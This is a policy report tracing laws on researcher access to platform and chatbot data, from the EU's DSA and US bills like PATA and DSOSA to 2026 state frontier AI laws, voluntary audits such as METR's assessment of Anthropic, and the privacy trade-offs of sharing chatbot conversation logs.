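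To find out what companies would do, Lenhart and Annika Springsteel launched a public tracker. According to the Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics' *Tracking Transparency to Enable Research*, the tracker copies platforms' own descriptions of their research tools, logs changes and outside assessments, and labels features that seem available only in the EU. They also ask researchers to report tools that don't work as described. Lenhart expected even gaps in availability to be useful, because advocates could ask a company exactly what prevented it from offering a European tool in other countries.

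### What the European law has delivered

The DSA lets researchers who meet its conditions, including those at nonprofits, study data that is already public on a platform. Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) explains that vetted academics can also request internal data, such as the exposure records.

The internal route took longest to open. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect that October. A national regulator decides each application. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator does most of this work. The platform can ask for changes to a request if it lacks the data or if sharing it would endanger security or confidential information. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that applicants must name the data they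 want without knowing what the platform collects. They must also provide strict security measures, which a small department may struggle to afford.

Access to public data has been frustrating as well, partly because platforms vet the applicants themselves. Meta's form has 53 questions, including one about date of birth, while X's has 11 required fields, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition*. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found Meta and TikTok the most restrictive of the platforms it examined. TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a closed online environment, checks every script they run and lets them export only aggregated results. These limits are excessive for posts that anyone can see, though they make sense for data such as a teenager's viewing history.

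The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) proposes a minimum standard for access to public data. Its companion brief (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) recommends that platforms support research on their users worldwide, in a particular country or region, and in a particular language, because a post that goes viral in Austria may reveal little about Sweden.

The Commission has begun to enforce the law. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. In December it fined X, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data and its application process put up needless barriers to research. American officials reacted with hostility. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision against X and called it a "secret censorship ruling", as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher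 access to data under the DSA* recounts. Also in December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship, including a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Researchers in the United States have gained little. They can apply to the Meta Content Library, but they need an ethics board's approval, which most civil society groups have no way to get, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box*. The same article calls X's price for meaningful data exorbitant.

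TikTok's research API is open to American academics. Rose Marie Santini and her colleagues at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro's NetLab suggest that this may be a Brussels Effect, since no law requires TikTok to offer the API outside the EU. But American pressure could explain it just as well. Politicians in Washington were threatening to ban the app in early 2023, when TikTok opened the API to Americans, months before it did so for Europeans.

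Advertising data shows the limits more clearly. According to NetLab UFRJ's *TikTok*, TikTok's ad library covers only ads shown in the EU and the UK. NetLab UFRJ also found that some of Meta's ad library features had spread from the EU to the UK, while Brazil had the least transparency of the three. Lenhart's caveat was therefore right, since companies have extended some tools beyond the EU and kept others within it.

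An American researcher can also apply directly under European law. Global Partners Digital (2026) notes that vetted access is open in principle to researchers anywhere. But the project must concern risks in the EU. The psychologist in Boston could ask what the app recommended to teenagers in France, but she couldn't demand the records of teenagers in Massachusetts. The French data would be informative if the company uses the same software in both countries.

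Lenhart's hope of dividing the industry has fared worse. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, lists supporters including child safety groups, psychologists and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. None of the supporters listed runs a large social network that would have to hand over data. Companies can no longer plausibly claim that research tools are impossible to build, but they still have stronger objections, especially those based on the First Amendment.

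### Research agreements and state laws

Lenhart had seen early on that national access laws would suit the internet poorly. She gave Hendrix the example of an Instagram photo of her with her German exchange student, and asked whose privacy law applies and which country's researchers may see it. In *A Vision for Regulatory Harmonization to Spur International Research*, Lenhart (2023) pointed out that DSOSA and PATA both rely on the FTC, which protects American consumers and presumably can't order companies to share foreigners' personal data. An American law alone would therefore be a poor basis for studying how Russian propaganda spreads through Ukraine.

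She wanted democracies to negotiate agreements that would let researchers work across countries and platforms, perhaps at a shared center. In 2022 Trahan and Cicilline had put a provision in the House version of the annual defense bill directing the State Department to start such talks. In May 2023 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked the Biden administration to negotiate a research center. Lenhart identified four areas where the countries would have to reconcile their laws:

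- **Privacy.** American research rules generally exempt public posts from ethics review, while European privacy law protects personal data even when it is public.
- **Research ethics.** European frameworks put more weight on individual rights, and American ones allow some risk to subjects in return for expected benefits.
- **Competition.** Researchers need to combine data from several platforms, but companies must not use the arrangement to fix prices or spy on one another.
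- **Illegal content.** An archive of removed posts might contain fictional sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in Canada but often legal in the United States.

Her models for the center included CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN is a useful legal model because its member governments agreed on common rules. But they also own the machines their scientists use, whereas the platforms own the data the center would need. An agreement between governments could remove a company's legal excuses for refusing to share data, but without an access law, the US government could not promise its partners any American data. In mid-2023 the White House and the European Commission jointly called independent research on platforms "crucially important". The council where they were discussing it last met in April 2024.

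By April 2025 Lenhart was looking to the states. In her Just Security article, *Leveraging International Standards to Protect U.S. Consumers Online, No Congress Required*, she acknowledged that First Amendment rulings would probably let states impose only a fraction of Europe's transparency rules. She proposed that a state pass a narrow requirement that courts would accept, and treat companies that follow a broader international standard, shaped by European law, as compliant. Expert bodies would keep the standard up to date, so states wouldn't each need their own specialists. However, attorneys general could enforce only the narrow requirement. A company that already follows the standard in Europe might find it convenient to follow it in the US too, but one that wants to keep its data private could meet only the narrow requirement.

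## 2023 to 2026: applying transparency bills to generative AI

Lenhart's 2025 proposal for state laws covered AI systems as well as social media. She had turned to generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces new text or images from patterns in existing material) in her first weeks at George Washington University. In February 2023 the *New York Times* printed on its front page a columnist's unsettling conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Reporters soon wrote that Congress had yet to propose any protection against AI's dangers. In *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI*, Lenhart (2023) called it "unfair" to claim that Congress wasn't ready, because members had already written thoughtful bills. She had begun circulating a list of these bills on April 12, and current and former congressional aides added to it.

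Lenhart was right that the bills existed, and she had helped write one of them. But Congress had passed none of the bills she went on to analyze, so they did not protect anyone using a chatbot in 2023.

### Which bills would cover a chatbot

In *Federal AI Legislation* (June 2023), Lenhart analyzed bills from 2021 and 2022. For each bill, she checked whether its definition of covered companies or products would include a generative AI tool, either as a separate product or as part of another, such as a search engine. No court had interpreted the bills, so she relied on what she understood Congress to have intended. She wrote that listing a bill did not mean that she or her institute endorsed it. The list included Republican bills on content moderation as well as DSOSA, so it isn't a guide to her own preferences.

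Suppose the teenager who watched self-harm videos starts talking about self-harm with a chatbot. The psychologist now wants to know how the chatbot responds. Under the 2022 version of PATA, she could request data only from a platform that met three conditions:

1. People can open accounts in order to create, share and view content made by users.
2. Users can make content that other users can see.
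3. The service is primarily a medium for users to interact with each other's content and for the platform to show them ads.

A standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT might meet the second condition, because it has accounts and its users can share links to their conversations. It would fail the third, because people mainly use it to read what the software writes. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, but ads satisfy only half of the third condition. Lenhart concluded that PATA would "likely not cover" standalone tools.

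A social network with a built-in chatbot, such as Instagram or X, meets all three conditions because of its ordinary posts. The chatbot's public reply to a post could appear in PATA's public collection if enough people saw it. The teenager's private chat is a harder case because PATA excludes private messages, and the agencies would have to decide whether a conversation with software is one. If they decided it wasn't, the psychologist could request chats held by Instagram but not the same kind of conversation held by ChatGPT.

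In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, Lenhart (2023) found no major changes related to generative AI in the version of PATA that Coons reintroduced that year. Applying her test to the December 2025 version, S.3292, gives the same results. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, the bill would cover services that let people open accounts, host what users create, and mainly serve user interaction and ads. ChatGPT far exceeds the bill's threshold of 50 million American users, but it would fall outside the bill because of what people use it for. A chatbot's public reply on a social network would enter the public collection if at least 10,000 people saw it.

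DSOSA was harder to apply, because its duties depend on whether a chatbot is an "interactive computer service" under Section 230. Lenhart worked through both possibilities:

- **If it isn't one,** the chatbot's maker has no duties. Large social networks would still have to assess the risks of any generative AI built into their services. Lenhart expected many of them also to count dangerous misinformation that other companies' tools produce in bulk.
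- **If it is one,** its maker could face any of the bill's duties, including researcher access and audits, depending on how many people use it.

Section 230 defines "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include most services that connect many people to a server, so a chatbot probably qualifies. But the law's immunity from lawsuits covers only content that somebody else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. DSOSA could therefore impose duties on a company that gets little protection from Section 230.

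Lenhart's two-way test leaves out another obstacle. DSOSA covers only services that store what users post, and its rules on researcher access, risk assessment and audits apply only to public-facing services. A chatbot company could argue that private conversations are neither posts nor public.

The Kids Online Safety Act would have covered the teenager's chatbot more directly. Its 2022 version applied to any "online platform that connects to the internet" that minors were likely to use, and included a program for researchers studying harms to minors. Lenhart thought this wording would cover most generative AI tools. In 2023, however, the Senate Commerce Committee narrowed the definition to focus on social media. That October, Lenhart wrote that the earlier researcher access bills "all focused on social media". This describes what their sponsors had in mind, but by her own reading the 2022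 wording of this bill was broader.

### Why broader definitions aren't enough

In the second part of *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI* (August 2023), Lenhart explained why drafters struggle with definitions. They want a law to cover future products, but every duty in it must make sense for every company it covers. Standalone chatbots create content but rely on users to spread it, so duties meant for companies that spread content may not suit chatbots.

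Her June report gave the example of a rule requiring companies to report how many posts they remove. A chatbot has no posts to remove, so the nearest equivalent might be how often it refuses a request or gives a distressed user a crisis line number. Lenhart urged lawmakers to decide what they wanted to learn from such reports before extending them to chatbots.

Lenhart suggested that Congress could write broad requirements and let the FTC adapt them to each kind of service, but warned that the Supreme Court was hostile to agencies making rules this way. In line with her warning, the Court ruled in June 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can still give the FTC this power, but must do so explicitly.

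Some later drafters named chatbots directly. In March 2026, an amendment to H.R. 7757, a bill on minors' use of online platforms, defined a chatbot as a consumer AI system that converses in ordinary language and produces or selects content in response to what the user enters (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This definition would include the teenager's chatbot whether or not it belonged to a social network. But naming chatbots settles only which companies a law covers, and Congress would still have to decide what they should disclose.

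### What to disclose, and to whom

Lenhart ended the transparency part of her June report by asking what meaningful transparency would be for the public, for researchers and auditors, and for regulators. She also asked whether companies could release information about how they train and red-team their systems, and how lawmakers should weigh such releases against privacy and security. She didn't propose answers, and she thought that finding them would take several groups of experts who seldom work together.

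A single disclosure about the teenager's chatbot can't serve everyone. Her parents need to know whether the company tested it on conversations about self-harm and what the chatbot does when a user is in danger. The psychologist needs the test conversations and the rate of bad answers so she can repeat the tests. A regulator should also see the prompts that defeated the safeguards, but publishing them could help people misuse the chatbot.

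Researchers are now asking different groups what information they need. In a survey for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026), participants imagine being a policymaker who has just read a chatbot's answer. They can get more information about the answer, such as a label saying AI wrote it, a list of sources or an explanation of how the system chose those sources. This would help someone judge a single answer, but it wouldn't tell the psychologist how the chatbot treats teenagers in general.

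*Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) supports extending researcher access and mandatory audits to AI, and cites scholars who would also extend parts of the DSA. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that many chatbot bills copy social media rules that don't work, such as age verification and blanket bans. But Ambrose, who writes for a think tank generally skeptical of heavy regulation, also recommends transparency. The objection therefore does little to weaken Lenhart's argument, which never depended on age verification or bans.

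In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined an AI law that would give researchers access to data "necessary to evaluate A.I. model performance". Lenhart, usually neutral in her bill lists, added that she was "really excited to see that text". Such data might show how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers in tests, but the psychologist would also need to know how often real teenagers ask the questions that lead to those answers.

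### Standards and funding before enforceable audits

By January 2024, Lenhart was complaining that lawmakers had "started from scratch" on AI while bills on privacy, competition and social media struggled for attention (Lenhart, 2024, *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought AI was so new that it required a special series of expert forums instead of ordinary public hearings.

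Her complaint is strongest for privacy, because she had found that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan 2022 bill, would cover companies that build generative AI and make some of them assess the impact of their algorithms. The complaint is weaker for researcher access, because by her analysis PATA would not have covered ChatGPT. Congress could have started from PATA's procedure for vetting researchers, but it would have had to rewrite the definition that excluded ChatGPT and decide which chatbot data to share.

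She also argued that the government couldn't enforce audits of AI without agreed standards. An auditor checking how a chatbot responds to teenagers who mention self-harm, for example, has to know how many conversations to test, which answers count as failures and how many failures are acceptable. Without a standard, two auditors could examine the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions, and the company could reasonably contest a fine. Europe's first platform audits had a similar problem because auditors often relied on benchmarks the companies had chosen.

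In 2022 Lenhart had said to "just start doing" audits and correct them along the way. The two views are compatible if companies start with trial audits and the government begins issuing penalties once it has standards. However, a company opposed to audits can keep arguing that the standards aren't ready.

Writing standards also costs money, and Lenhart found that nearly every bill on her list needed NIST to work on them. She pointed out that Congress can authorize spending without appropriating the funds. She wanted to see what Congress would fund in 2024, both at NIST and at the agencies that buy and use AI.

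Lenhart noted that states could write recognized standards into their own laws if Congress failed to act, but added, "I'm not advocating for this approach". By April 2025 she was advocating it in a Just Security article, which cited a 2024 Colorado law that required companies using high-risk AI to consider NIST's risk framework, an international standard called ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent.

A month later, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Lenhart (2025), in *Do We Need a 'NIST for the States'*, called that the "laziest and most dangerous approach" and proposed that states create their own standards body to do shared research, issue common frameworks and represent them in international negotiations. She still thought a federal law would work better, but NIST faced budget cuts and she didn't expect Congress to act without major reforms. Her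 ideal AI policy included "researcher access to training data", along with risk assessments, audits and privacy rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025.

Lenhart has published little about generative AI since then. *Next Steps* (Lenhart, 2025), a white paper from July, dealt more broadly with the ethics of research on data that online services gather about people. She has no known published opinion on the state laws that followed.

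### What the state laws disclose

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. The laws place their main duties on the largest developers.

| Law | What the public sees | What state officials see | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | The company's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, within 15 days; summaries of the risks of models used inside the company | Not required |
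| RAISE Act, New York, from January 1, 2027 | The company's safety framework | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | Not required |
| SB 315, Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Disclosures similar to those in the other two states | Also similar | Yearly, from 2028 |

None of the three appears to give outside researchers a right to data. Like anyone else, the psychologist can read what the companies publish. In California, companies may redact those documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

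*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of that law. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This is tougher than DSOSA, which would have punished a company for misreporting its safeguards. California's law also requires companies to explain how they use national and international standards. This resembles Lenhart's plan for the states, but companies can choose which standards to follow and how closely.

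The Illinois audits come closest to her 2022 proposals. No other state had required annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits will be internal if the companies hire the auditors, as platforms do under the DSA. Even a rigorous audit would cover only the questions the law sets, which don't include the psychologist's.

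Her questions would mostly fall outside these laws. SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a risk assessment under it won't include one teenager's conversation about self-harm. Another California law, on companion chatbots, comes closer to her questions. From July 2027, it will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users in danger were not referred.

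### What voluntary access permits

Some AI companies let outsiders examine internal evidence without a law requiring it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR used internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to estimate how fast its models were improving on well-specified tasks. It estimated that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

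Lenhart had described this kind of "independent check" to Hendrix in 2023. The company assessed its own risk, and outsiders with access to internal evidence found that it had underestimated part of that risk. Voluntary access can therefore produce findings that embarrass the company granting it.

Readers can't fully check METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, since publishing a faster research method could worsen the risk METR was measuring. But Anthropic had an interest in the decision, and no independent party ruled on it. Under PATA, the FTC would decide whether a paper revealed a trade secret. An AI law could similarly let a government agency see the redacted evidence and decide what the public should see. Without such a law, Anthropic can also decline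 to let METR return.

### Should researchers see people's conversations with chatbots?

METR assessed how fast AI is improving, but the psychologist needs usage data, meaning records of what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. These records matter more than they would for social media because a chatbot has no public feed to scrape. She can pose as a teenager and test the replies, but this won't show her how many real teenagers talk to chatbots about self-harm or how those conversations change over several weeks. The Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology, reports that almost every researcher it consulted about measuring AI's psychological and social effects had run into some version of this problem. It argues that the missing data also keeps psychologists from finding harms nobody has named yet.

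Companies do publish some figures. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so that was more than a million people. OpenAI chose what to count and how to count it, and nobody outside the company had the records to check the result.

The strongest reason for caution is that people tell chatbots things they would never post. Lenhart's 2023 report compared prompts to search queries, which can reveal sensitive facts even when a user never states them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. Chat logs would be harder to make anonymous, since people describe their families, jobs and illnesses at length. Users might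 also stop asking chatbots for help if they feared that strangers could read their chats.

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considers three ways to share information about how people use AI. Users can donate their conversations, companies can publish transparency reports, or companies can share data directly with researchers. Users consent to donation, but a teenager hiding self-harm from her parents is unlikely to volunteer. Transparency reports protect privacy better but let companies choose which questions to answer. Direct sharing would give researchers the most information, but it carries the greatest risk of exposing someone.

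Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a compromise Anthropic has tried. Outside researchers, including METR, wrote questions about a sample of conversations. Anthropic's software analyzed the conversations and gave the researchers only aggregate results, without transcripts or identifying information about users. METR's sample had about 250,000 conversations from Claude Code, a programming tool. The researchers had about 60 days to analyze the results and prepare initial findings. Anthropic published the results it had given them, which came to 2,077 rows of data.

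With this system the psychologist could learn how often people mention self-harm and how often Claude suggests professional help. But she couldn't read the conversations to check whether the software had mistaken a dark joke for a crisis, or missed a crisis because the user was vague. The samples came only from consumer accounts, which Anthropic limits to adults, so she would learn little about teenagers. A law could keep the aggregate approach for most questions and let vetted researchers read a small random sample of conversations in a secure room to measure the software's errors. Lenhart called for access to training data in 2025, but that wouldn't show researchers what a chatbot told the teenager, so the law would also have to cover usage data explicitly.
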